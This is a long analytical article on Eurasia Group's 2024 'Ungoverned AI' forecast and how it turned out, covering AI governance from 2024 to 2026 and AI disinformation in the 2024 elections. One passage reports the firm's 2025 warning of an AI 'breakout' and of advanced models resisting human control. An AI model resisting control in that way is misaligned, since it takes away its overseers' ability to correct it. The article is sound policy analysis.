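# "Ungoverned AI" in Eurasia Group's Top Risks 2024: the forecast and how it turned out

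## What the report said, how it ranked AI and how it was received

Eurasia Group is a political risk consultancy in New York that advises investors and companies on how politics may affect them. The political scientist Ian Bremmer founded it in 1998 and is its president; Cliff Kupchan is its chairman. Every January the two publish *Top Risks*, a free list of the ten political risks they consider most likely to play out that year. Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2024* (2024), published on 8 January, ranked "Ungoverned AI" fourth. In that entry, about a thousand words long, Bremmer and Kupchan predicted that artificial intelligence would develop faster than governments could control it.

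Eurasia Group (2024) said the report was meant to help investors, companies and the public prepare for the year. The report also advertises the firm. GZERO Media, a news outlet that Eurasia Group owns and Bremmer also heads, summarizes the list each January and grades it each December. This ownership matters because GZERO's grades are almost the only ones available.

### How the ranking works

Bremmer explained the method that week on the podcast of Preet Bharara, a former federal prosecutor. The firm rates each risk on likelihood, imminence and impact. Bremmer said that the firm has about 250 staff and that the work takes up much of their thinking in the last couple of months of the year. The firm also picks "red herrings", popular fears it considers overblown, such as a US-China crisis in 2024.

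Bremmer did not say how the firm combines the three criteria, and the published list gives only the final order. A risk ranked fourth could therefore be almost certain but minor, or less likely but disastrous, and readers have to guess which from the text.

Top Risks 2024 ranked AI fourth, behind the American election and its effect on US democracy, the possible spread of the war in Gaza, and the de facto partition of Ukraine. The risks ranked below AI were cooperation among Russia, Iran and North Korea, China's weak economy, the contest for critical minerals, the after-effects of inflation, the El Niño weather pattern, and the cost to companies of America's culture wars. In their introduction, Bremmer and Kupchan called AI the year's "wild card" and expected governments to react only after something had gone wrong.

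### The argument of the entry

The forecast followed an unusually busy year for AI policy, and Eurasia Group (2024) listed five initiatives from 2023. Leading American AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The United States, China and most of the G20 signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. President Joe Biden issued an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government (Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025). The European Union reached agreement on its AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. The United Nations convened a high-level advisory body on AI, and the entry disclosed that Bremmer was a member. Only the executive order and the AI Act had legal force, and the AI Act had not yet taken effect.

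Bremmer and Kupchan gave four reasons why all this would leave a governance gap between what AI systems can do and what laws, agreements and institutions can oversee.

"Ungoverned AI" began with politics, predicting that governments would settle for what they could all accept and technology companies did not see as a constraint on their business, and that this would be too little. Testing of the largest models would be patchy. There would be no agreement on how to treat closed models and open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run (the entry's term is "open-source AI"). No rule would make companies assess a tool's effect on a population before releasing it. A scientific panel for AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would be a useful first step, but it would take time and would not by itself fix AI's risks, just as the climate panel had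 not fixed climate change.

Inertia meant that leaders would turn to wars and the economy once AI was no longer the main topic, and that it would take a major crisis to bring their attention back. Defection meant that governments and companies would abandon non-binding commitments, or refuse to join them, as the commercial and geopolitical rewards of AI grew. The last reason was technological speed. Top Risks 2024 said that AI capabilities were doubling roughly every six months and that OpenAI's GPT-5 would arrive within the year.

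The entry does not rank these causes by importance, but Bremmer called speed the most important in Big Think's *10 biggest world threats of 2024, ranked* (2024). If speed is the main cause, governments could pass every law they had planned and the gap could still widen, so passing those laws would not be enough to show that the forecast had failed.

Bremmer and Kupchan argued that AI was already "well beyond plausible containment", so governance should aim less at the technology than at the business models behind its expansion and the incentives (capitalism, geopolitics and human ingenuity) that push it in dangerous directions. This is the entry's most interesting idea and its least developed. They thought no mechanism in prospect would come close to doing this, and they did not propose one. They expected the result to be a "Wild West" like social media, with more potential for harm.

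This is a very high bar. Safety tests and reporting duties apply to models, not the profit motive, so by this standard the 2023 initiatives could all have worked as intended and AI would still have been ungoverned. The claim is also hard to square with what Bremmer told Bharara. Asked how to govern AI, he said governments must work with the technology companies, since these "really have sovereignty over it", and added that companies cooperate only where the rules suit their business models. But a scheme that needs the companies' consent is poorly suited to constraining how they make money. Bremmer partly conceded this, as he expected good governance on some issues and none on others. He thought the Americans were closest to making such cooperation work, and that the Europeans were more ambitious but less able to put their rules into practice because they were not working with the companies.

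Bremmer and Kupchan saw disinformation, false or misleading content spread to deceive, as one of two main AI dangers for 2024. They expected domestic and foreign actors, notably Russia, to use generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request) to influence election campaigns and sow chaos "on an unprecedented scale". They wrote that four billion people would go to the polls that year, although their own introduction put the figure at a third of the world's population, which is under three billion. They also judged AI-created and algorithm-driven disinformation more likely than any other factor to cause a crisis in global democracy. They expected it to make wars worse too, and gave the example of AI-generated fake stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, which Kremlin propagandists had spread and Republican lawmakers had then cited as reasons to refuse Ukraine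 aid.

The other danger was proliferation, the spread of powerful AI to more countries, companies and individuals. Until then, the United States and China had dominated the field. The entry predicted that in 2024 new players would build or acquire breakthrough capabilities, including state-backed language models and tools for intelligence work. It also predicted that open models would make accidents more likely and help rogue actors develop weapons.

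The report did not list takeover by a superhuman AI. In *The US vs. Itself*, a TED interview on the day the report was published, Bremmer (2024) set that fear aside for the near term and said he was talking about bad actors, and about indifferent ones with "challenging business models".

### AI's place on the list, 2023 to 2026

AI had stood one place higher the year before, and it fell to eighth the year after.

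| Year | Place | Title | What ranked above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | Weapons of mass disruption | Russia; Xi Jinping's power in China |
| 2024 | 4 | Ungoverned AI | US politics; the Middle East; Ukraine |
| 2025 | 8 | AI unbound | Lack of global leadership; Trump's power at home; US-China relations; Trump's economic policy; Russia; Iran; US and Chinese trade disruption |
| 2026 | 8 | AI eats its users | US political upheaval; China's lead in electric technology; US intervention in Latin America; weak European governments; Russia's hybrid war with NATO; US state capitalism; Chinese deflation |

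Eurasia Group's 2023 entry, *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, was about manipulation. ChatGPT, launched weeks before the entry came out, generated the title in under five seconds. Bremmer and Kupchan feared that cheap synthetic content would leave most citizens unable to tell fact from fiction. Populists would get armies of human-like bots, autocrats would get better propaganda and surveillance, and companies would face impersonated executives and fake waves of public anger that could move markets.

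A year later, Bremmer (2024) wrote in *Hold us accountable* that the firm had been "furthest ahead of the curve" on this call. He argued that very few political leaders had been thinking about AI's disruptive power in January 2023, but that it was a leading concern for them by the end of the year. This is good evidence that the firm picked the right subject, but weaker evidence for its forecast, which had called 2023 a "tipping point" and named elections in Spain, Pakistan and Poland as places to watch. Bremmer's review did not revisit those elections, and it described mass disinformation as something still to come. He was more critical of other calls, and described the energy crunch he had predicted as the report's biggest miss.

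The 2025 entry was darker than the 2024 one, despite its lower rank. Bremmer and Kupchan (2025) expected the few existing safeguards to erode. They pointed to Trump's promise to repeal the executive order, the California governor's rejection of a bill on the most expensive models, and European regulators' growing fatigue. They also warned of an uncontrollable AI "breakout" and expected the most advanced models to show increasing signs of resisting human control. These concerns were much closer to the kind of risk Bremmer had set aside a year earlier.

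In December 2025, *Top risks of 2025, reviewed*, from Eurasia Group's own outlet GZERO Media, called the AI risk the hardest of the ten to evaluate, because so much AI development happens out of view, and concluded that the forecast "may have been a bit early". It gave two odd reasons: China had pushed the Trump administration into allowing chip exports, and the Chinese Communist Party had kept AI from disturbing its politics. Neither has much bearing on Bremmer and Kupchan's prediction that governments would choose light regulation and let cooperation weaken. If anything, Washington's retreat on chips seems to support that prediction.

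For 2026 the subject changed again. Eurasia Group (2026) expected leading AI companies, under pressure to justify their valuations, to copy social media and profit from users' attention and trust. Its examples include advertising built into chatbot conversations and AI companions that steer people toward purchases. It now saw the near-term threat as "the decline of thinking, feeling, and social humans". This develops the point about incentives that the 2024 entry had raised but not developed.

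AI's fall in the ranking does not suggest that the firm came to think AI safer. The list compares ten risks for a single year, and much of what ranked above AI concerned Trump's return to office. When the ranking fell, Bremmer still complained that regulation was not keeping up with innovation, according to CBS News' *International leadership, Trump's presidency and AI named as geopolitical risks for 2025* (2025). A year later, according to Axios' *Ian Bremmer* (2026), he and Kupchan called the AI boom the greatest opportunity and danger humanity had ever created, with "next to no governance, alignment, or coordination". By then AI also figured in other entries, such as the 2026 item on electric technology, which depends partly on whether China can power and deploy AI at scale.

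### Reception

Most of the coverage repeated the list. CBS News' *Top geopolitical risks for 2024 include "Ungoverned AI"* (2024) put AI in the headline, then quoted Bremmer on American democracy and printed the titles of the ten risks. RNZ's *Ian Bremmer's top ten list of global threats for 2024* (2024) also relayed the list, to introduce an interview with him. Bremmer himself presented the risks to TIME's readers in a column, *The Top 10 Global Risks for 2024* (2024).

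The long interviews were more informative, mainly because Bremmer explained things the entry leaves out. He told Big Think that he was an "AI-optimist" who dwells on the dangers because plenty of well-funded people are already working on the benefits. He thought proliferation would be hard to stop because, while nuclear weapons can be kept to a few states, advanced AI would reach huge numbers of people, including careless tinkerers, companies indifferent to side effects, criminals and terrorists. He compared AI governance to financial regulation in his interview with TED. Countries with very different economic systems all need working financial markets, so they have reason to spot a crisis early and respond together, and he wanted the same for AI.

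Bharara came closest to challenging the report. He warned Bremmer that he would take issue with parts of it, asked how the previous year's list had done, and teased him for having "copped out" of predicting whether there would be a recession. On AI, there was one question and a joke about how easy it would be to get governments and companies to cooperate, and then they moved on to climate change.

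Independent criticism of the entry is hard to find. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy fellow and former member of the European Parliament, discussed it in GZERO Media's *AI regulation means adapting old laws for new tech* (2024), but GZERO is part of Eurasia Group. Ifri (2025), a French foreign policy institute, wrote about the industry in general, describing a "geopolitical doxa", or received opinion, that banks, specialized firms and consultancies sell to companies. Nobody outside the firm appears to have systematically scored the forecasts in *Top Risks*.

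The remaining reviews, published by GZERO Media, do admit errors. *Reviewing the Top Risks of 2020* acknowledged that the firm had published that year's list when news of the coronavirus was still almost entirely confined to Chinese social media. But the reviewers are not independent of the reports. *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024*, which judged AI technologies to be still "in their infancy", includes a note that Willis Sparks had contributed to the reports for 20 years.

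### Why the forecast is hard to score

Near the end of the entry, Bremmer and Kupchan call AI a "gray rhino", a term for a large, visible and probable threat that people neglect until it arrives. They write that it "may or may not have a disruptive impact on markets or geopolitics" in 2024, "but sooner or later it will". No event in 2024 could contradict this forecast, and no later event could either, because it gives no date. The hedge also undercuts the ranking, since the list is supposed to contain the risks most likely to play out within the year. Bremmer was less careful when he told TED, on the day the report came out, that the gap between technology and government in 2024 "will create crises".

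The entry gives no probabilities. Forecasting tournaments ask for them so that forecasts can be scored. A common measure, the Brier score, is in its simplest form the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Bremmer told Bharara, without much confidence, that Trump had a 60% chance of winning the 2024 election. Trump won, so that forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The firm had called the race essentially a coin toss when it announced the report, a forecast that scores 0.25 whoever wins. Bremmer also put the chance of direct military strikes between the United States and Iran at 20% or more, but he gave no number for AI.

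Vague wording also makes forecasts less accurate. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker, Mellers and colleagues (2018) rounded the numerical probabilities in 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions, and accuracy consistently fell.

The hedge covers only the damage AI might do, however. Bremmer and Kupchan stated flatly that the governance gap would become evident in 2024, and several of their supporting claims are specific enough to check:

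- Testing of the largest models would stay patchy, with no agreement on open versus closed models and no duty to assess effects on the public before release.
- Most leaders' attention would move from AI to wars and the economy.
- Companies or governments would break non-binding commitments or decline to join them.
- AI capabilities would double about every six months, and OpenAI would release GPT-5 in 2024.
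- Russia and others would use generative AI in elections on an unprecedented scale, and combatants would make increasing use of it in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.
- New countries and companies would acquire breakthrough AI, including state-backed language models.
- Open models would make it easier for rogue actors to develop and use new weapons.

Only the GPT-5 claim can be judged with a yes or no, because the others depend on how much patchiness, drift or disinformation one thinks Top Risks 2024 was predicting.

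## Whether politics, inertia and defection held back AI governance

The claims that Bremmer and Kupchan tied to politics were about model testing, open-weight models, impact assessments and a scientific panel. Most came true, though some were very safe predictions.

### Model testing

Governments began testing advanced models in 2024, but only when developers let them. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, where leading companies backed the idea of governments testing models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading laboratories had still not given the institute pre-release access to their models.

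The American institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, said in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that each agreement provided for access to the company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

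Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these agreements are not legally binding. They covered two companies and gave the institute no power to block a model that did badly in testing. Eurasia Group had predicted a "scattershot approach" to testing, which fairly describes 2024. The description became less accurate in August 2025, when, according to the law firm CMS (2026), the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply. Those rules require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them.

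### Open-weight models

The US government did take a position on open-weight models in 2024, which was not to restrict them for the time being. In an executive order, Biden had directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study them. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered restricting the release of model weights, promoting openness, or monitoring the field and staying ready to act, and recommended monitoring. NTIA (2024) wanted the government to track indicators for specific risks, set thresholds that would signal a possible change of policy, and restrict access to models if the evidence justified it.

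This was a reasonable plan for the models of mid-2024. But nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a restriction imposed after evidence of harm appears can only apply to later models.

It was also only one country's plan. The AI Act instead exempted open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks, and no international agreement settled the matter. Bremmer and Kupchan were right about this, but countries and companies that benefit from open models had little reason to agree to restrict them.

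### Impact assessments

The prediction about impact assessments is more complicated, because the EU passed a law requiring them in 2024 but has since postponed the requirement. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, certain organizations must assess how a high-risk AI system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms to those groups, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if the harms occur. They must then send the results to a regulator.

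The duty to carry out this assessment applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organizations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not apply to the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, who can release it to hundreds of millions of people without one. Such a release seems closer to what Bremmer and Kupchan had in mind.

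The duty was due to apply from August 2026. A month earlier, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that moved the date to 2 December 2027 for these uses. Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities have until August 2030. So as of December 2026, no one has had to carry out an assessment under Article 27.

Even so, Bremmer and Kupchan's claim of "no requirements" was too strong when they wrote it. European data protection law had required impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data since 2018, and Article 27 lets organizations build on those assessments.

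Eurasia Group did see the pressure that led to the delay. Its companion note on Europe, *Top Risks of 2024* (2024), warned that the EU had gone further than any other jurisdiction on AI governance and that the burden could hurt European competitiveness. CMS also blames the postponement on late standards and guidance. But the Omnibus also tightened parts of the AI Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it banned AI "nudifier" applications and gave the EU's AI Office more supervisory power, and it left most of the transparency rules to start in August 2026 as planned.

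### The scientific panel

The UN's independent scientific panel on AI produced a preliminary report about two and a half years after the forecast. The high-level advisory body, on which Bremmer sat, had recommended the panel, according to Minkara of the UN's information center in Washington. UN members agreed to create the panel in September 2024, according to Aletihad's *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* (2025), and the General Assembly established it in August 2025.

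The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States had asked for the recorded vote and strongly objected to the panel's creation.

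In July, the UN (2026) published the preliminary report, with a full one to follow in 2027. The panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, which is close to Bremmer and Kupchan's argument. It also raised a problem they had not discussed. Governing AI well takes evidence, but conclusive evidence may arrive too late to prevent harm.

The comparison with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is only partly apt. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the IPCC takes six to seven years over each assessment, partly because governments review drafts and approve the summaries. The UN's AI panel reports every year and is meant to work free of government influence. That makes it faster but may also make its findings easier for governments to ignore. Its independence from industry is less clear,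 because four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies.

A less formal body had already done some of this work. After Bletchley, the British government commissioned an international report on AI safety from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel. The group published an interim version in May 2024 and the full report in January 2025. The report has not settled much, but it provided a shared scientific account of AI's risks sooner than the forecast implied.

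### Inertia

The prediction about inertia was the least accurate. It depended on AI no longer being "the current thing", which has not happened. Governments have held a global summit on AI roughly every six to twelve months since the one at Bletchley.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | A joint declaration on the risks of advanced AI |
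| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; China did not sign the ministerial statement | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organizations; the US and UK refused | A declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Voluntary initiatives on access, research and safety |

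The next summit is in Geneva in June 2027. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held there in July 2026, brought together several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

Legislators did not lose interest either. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings rose by 21% in 2024 across 75 countries. American states passed 131 AI-related laws in 2024, up from 49 in 2023, and federal agencies issued 59 AI-related regulations, more than double the year before. These counts measure activity rather than strictness, so a speech in favor of subsidies for data centers counts as much as one in favor of safety tests.

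Governments still paid attention to AI, but they focused less on safety and more on growth and security. In January 2025, Bremmer and Kupchan pointed out that the French hosts had renamed the "AI Safety Summit" the "AI Action Summit" and given it a more growth-oriented mandate. At the summit in Paris that February, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month, and in June its US counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

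The New Delhi summit continued in this direction. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described a shift from safety toward spreading AI and getting people to use it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration, then signed by 86 countries and two international organizations, contained no concrete commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave a later count of 89 countries and the EU. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that, on the sidelines, India joined an American-led alliance on chip supply chains meant to counter China's AI efforts.

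Bremmer and Kupchan predicted that AI governance would lose urgency as other priorities pushed AI aside. It did lose urgency, but mostly from 2025, and because AI had itself become one of the main economic priorities and governments were reluctant to slow it down. This is arguably worse for regulation than neglect, because a crisis might get neglectful leaders to pay attention again, but leaders who want faster growth have reasons to resist regulation even when they are paying attention.

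### Defection

There is good evidence that companies kept their voluntary promises unevenly, but less that they defected from them in 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

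Under this method, a company that kept a promise without publishing the evidence scores the same as one that broke it. The problem is worst for security, where describing defenses in detail can help attackers, so the 17% probably understates what companies did. Still, outsiders cannot rely on a commitment they have no way to check, and the low scores are a fair measure of how little they could check. The study also does not show that the companies' behavior got worse over time, which is what defection would mean.

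The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline. Signatories promised to publish, by the Paris summit, a framework explaining which risks would be intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025, when there were twenty signatories. A company could also keep the promise by publishing a weak framework.

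A clearer case of defection came in July 2025, when Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Companies were still joining such schemes in 2024. Apple, for example, signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2024.

Among governments, China was an early holdout, declining to join the Seoul ministerial statement. The large changes came after Trump took office in January 2025. On his first day, he revoked Biden's executive order, which ended the duty to report safety tests to the government. This was a serious loss for AI governance, but it was not quite defection in the entry's sense, because the order was binding American policy and not an agreement with others.

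The Paris summit, three weeks later, fits the prediction better. The United States refused to sign the declaration, and so did Britain, which had hosted the first summit. But the British government complained that it included too little on practical governance and national security. That is not obviously defection for commercial gain, though critics suspected that Britain mainly wanted to stay close to the United States.

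A year later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, although its delegation head, Michael Kratsios, had said the day before, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Aletihad, 2026). These positions are compatible because the declaration imposed no obligations. Counting signatures is therefore a limited test of defection, since governments have little reason to abandon an agreement that requires nothing of them.

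### The firm's verdict and the laws that followed

In January 2025, Eurasia Group (2025) recalled its warning that efforts to establish AI guardrails would be insufficient. It acknowledged that initiatives from the EU, the Council of Europe and the UN had "come to fruition" in 2024, but said they would not keep pace with the technology without strong and sustained support from governments and companies. The original entry had claimed both that regulatory efforts would falter and that they would fall short of what was needed. The firm now mainly defended the second claim, which is harder to disprove because it depends on how much governance one thinks AI needs.

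The best evidence for the forecast was the defeat of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures, including risk assessments before release, for models costing more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Bremmer and Kupchan thought the bill might return in 2025, and Newsom signed a milder version, SB 53, that September. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.

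Other states have gone further. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The audits fill an important gap in California's approach, under which companies largely report on themselves.

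These laws legally require some of what companies had voluntarily promised in Seoul, but they are vulnerable to federal challenge. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law, as Bremmer and Kupchan expected. The forecast was right for 2024, when American states had no comparable safety law in force for the most advanced models, but "ungoverned" would be too strong a word for the United States in 2027.

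### Existing law

Marietje Schaake raised a more basic objection to the label in the discussion that accompanied the report's launch. GZERO Media reported her argument that discrimination was already illegal, antitrust rules already mattered, and governments were already responsible for national security. She said AI had changed how these principles are threatened, but not the responsibility to uphold them. In her view, much of the work was to enforce existing law in new settings.

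Laws that were not written for AI still apply to it. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a model makes the decision. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission used consumer protection law to bring five cases over deceptive claims about AI or deceptive uses of it. Competition law can even constrain the business models that Bremmer and Kupchan thought no mechanism would constrain. In September 2025 a federal judge ruling on remedies in the Google search monopoly case barred the company from exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini AI app as well as for search.

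But most of these laws apply after someone has been harmed, and a victim or regulator has to show what happened. They are much less useful against a model that helps someone build a weapon, because that harm needs to be prevented. In 2024, none of them required developers to test a model before releasing it. Schaake is right that AI was never lawless, but the forecast's narrower claim about the most advanced models mostly holds.

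The strongest example in her favor came later, in national security. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could see top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls, which long predate modern AI, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

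Bremmer and Kupchan did not anticipate this in the 2024 entry. They had expected governments to accept whatever technology companies did not see as a constraint, but an administration that opposed AI regulation took two leading models off the market. This kind of governance is odd, however, because it rests more on official discretion than on published rules. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

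## Whether AI disinformation disrupted the 2024 elections

Bremmer and Kupchan expected ungoverned AI to do its first serious damage in elections. They predicted that generative AI would make convincing fakes cheap to produce, and that foreign and domestic actors, notably Russia, would use them to influence campaigns. Bots and social media echo chambers would spread the fakes to voters, especially in divided Western societies, and those voters would lose trust in democracy. Eurasia Group thought this "AI-created and algorithm-driven disinformation" was more likely than anything else to set off a crisis in global democracy.

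An AI fake may reach few people, and even one that millions see may not change any votes. AI content appeared in most countries that held elections in 2024, but it was a small part of the misinformation there and seldom reached a large audience. Nobody has shown that it decided a national election.

The electorate was also smaller than the entry's four billion. OpenAI put it at over two billion voters in 50 countries.

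### How much AI content appeared

The widest count is *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), published by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Zurich. It covered all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and listed 215 incidents of generative AI use, with at least one in 80% of the countries. Candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents and foreign actors 20%, while 46% had no known source. Bremmer and Kupchan were right to expect foreign actors, who produced over a third of the incidents with a known source, but politicians used AI in their own countries' elections more often.

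IPIE also found that 69% of the incidents were "described as having a harmful role". IPIE's *Global trend of widespread role of GenAI in national elections in 2024* (2025) drew on media reports, which a scientific panel then vetted. Relying on media reports makes the figure weaker evidence of harm than it sounds, because journalists are more likely to write about a sinister deepfake than about a candidate who used AI to translate a leaflet.

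In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database of AI uses kept by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using photo editors or voice actors.

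That is good evidence that AI was not essential to the fakes people actually made. It is weaker evidence about the danger Bremmer and Kupchan had in mind, which depends on scale, because a few hundred dollars is cheap for one video, but at that price ten thousand different videos would be expensive.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation during the British general election campaign and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Its final report, quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), called the American volumes "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate".

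King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*, an earlier study by the institute, reported AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections. That figure is not directly comparable with IPIE's. The study came out in May 2024, and its total included elections that had not happened yet. It also counted interference, whereas IPIE counted any political use.

*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects several groups' estimates of AI's share of misleading or viral content. These include figures from the fact-checkers at Logically Facts and from the News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit.

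| Sample | Share involving AI |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | About 1% |
| Content that fact-checkers reviewed in Bangladesh | 1.9% |
| 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| US election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during major elections | Under 1% |

The agreement is impressive given how different the samples are, although fact-checkers can only count the AI content they recognize. Meta's figure is the weakest. *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) compared AI content about elections, politics and social topics with fact-checked misinformation on all subjects, so AI's share of election misinformation alone was presumably higher. Meta also had an interest in reporting that its rules had worked.

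Dozens of companies promised in February 2024 to help keep deceptive AI content out of that year's elections, and their safeguards may have worked to some extent. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, reported that the company's image generator had rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Biden, Harris and their running mates in the month before the American election. Many of the requests were probably jokes, but the refusals are some evidence that AI fakes were scarce partly because companies restricted their tools, a form of governance that Bremmer and Kupchan expected to be too weak.

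### Russia and other covert operations

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) described four networks that had used its models to produce at least some content about elections. Only one, in Rwanda, focused solely on elections. Most of the networks' posts received few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI placed all the election-related operations in the second-lowest of six categories of impact. The deceptive activity that attracted the most attention in its case studies was a hoax about the use of AI.

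OpenAI can monitor only its own users, so a competent intelligence service could have avoided detection by running an open-weight model on its own computers. But it would still have had to post the results somewhere, and Meta, which can monitor posts on its platforms, saw much the same pattern. Clegg wrote that covert networks had made "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains" from generative AI, and that most had struggled to build real audiences.

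Russia took part in the disinformation, as Bremmer and Kupchan predicted. Stockwell reports in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* that networks linked to the Russian state put xenophobic AI images on Facebook pages aimed at British voters. In October and November 2024, Meta blocked most attempts to reach Americans by Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates news websites. Fake videos linked to Russia were posted on X and Telegram instead, so Meta's figures don't include them.

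However, some of the best-known Russian efforts hardly needed AI. One video that Microsoft attributed to a Russian group falsely accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run, and its makers hired an actor. Microsoft had also seen some groups go back to simpler methods after trying AI, according to the Atlantic Council (2024). American intelligence agencies concluded in September 2024 that generative AI was speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionized them.

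Before Taiwan's election in January, a China-based operation also used AI, circulating deepfake videos that promoted a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Carr and Köhler (2024) reported in *AI-pocalypse Now?* that Microsoft called this the first confirmed use of AI-generated material by a state to influence a foreign election. Others quickly exposed the deception.

### The New Hampshire robocall

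The most famous American case happened two weeks after the forecast. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election".

The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the American communications regulator, shows how easy this was. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script that included "malarkey", a favorite word of Biden's. He paid a street magician he knew $150 to turn it into a recording with commercial voice-cloning software. Kramer then gave a calling company a list of likely Democratic voters and had the calls display the number of a local Democrat who was running the write-in campaign for Biden. The company placed 9,581 calls in one evening.

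AI generated the voice, but the rest of the scheme relied on ordinary campaign services. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a human impersonator could have made the same recording. Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer denied the calls had lowered turnout and pointed to Biden's comfortable win. The win shows that the calls did not change the result, but some voters may still have stayed home because of them.

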